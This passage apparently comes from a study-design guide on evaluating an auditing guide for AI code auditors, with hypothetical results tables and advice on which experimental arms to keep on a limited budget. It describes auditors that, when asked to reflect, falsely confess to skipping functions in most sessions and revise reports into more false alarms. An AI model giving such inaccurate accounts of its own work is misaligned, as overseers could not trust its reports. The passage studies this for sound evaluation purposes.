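In this last example, the guide has the same effect as in the table of real improvement, and the lab compares the two full-guide arms. The rows on skipping cover all 720 sessions in each arm.

| | Neutral request | Reflection request |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted faults, first report | 61% and 9% | 62% and 9% |
| Unlisted faults, revised report | 61% and 9% | 65% and 15% |
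| Admits skipping a function, when it did | 12 of 80 | 74 of 82 |
| Admits skipping a function, when it did not | 6 of 640 | 510 of 638 |

The reflection request produced 584 self-findings, compared with 18 without it. Only 74 of the 584, or 13%, match the log, barely more than the 11% that would match if every session included a confession. The one-point gap between the first reports is noise.

Looking back also made the audit worse. The revised reports contained a few more true faults and many more false ones, and d′ fell from 1.65 to 1.42. Liu and Gao saw something similar in a small preliminary test, where they asked an auditor to revisit its verdicts in light of a program's notes. The auditor changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes wrongly flagged patched functions. The lab should conclude that the request helped only if most of the confessions match the log, or if the revised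 reports gain hits without a matching rise in false alarms.

### If money allows only three arms

The full study takes 3,600 audits. If the lab can afford only 2,160, it should keep the bare-instruction, placebo and full-guide arms. The guide could beat the placebo only because the placebo lowered the score, as the irrelevant text did for Sonnet, and the lab couldn't detect this without the bare arm.

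The lab can then no longer claim that the advice, rather than the list, produced the gain on listed faults. The results on unlisted faults are partial evidence. If an auditor given the full guide finds more unlisted faults than one given the placebo, without raising more false alarms, the advice is the likely reason, because the list doesn't mention those faults. If it finds no more, the advice may be useless, or it may add eight points while the list distracts the auditor and takes away eight. Only a test of the guide without the list can separate these two cases. A lab whose users will write their own fault lists should therefore test the guide without the list instead of the full guide, and give up any claim about the list.

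The lab can still study reflection by copying each saved full-guide conversation and sending the neutral request to one copy and the reflection request to the other. This requires one extra reply per session instead of a whole audit. The lab shouldn't drop the clean versions or the unlisted faults to save money. Without them, the full guide in the priming example would look like a 22-point improvement over the placebo.
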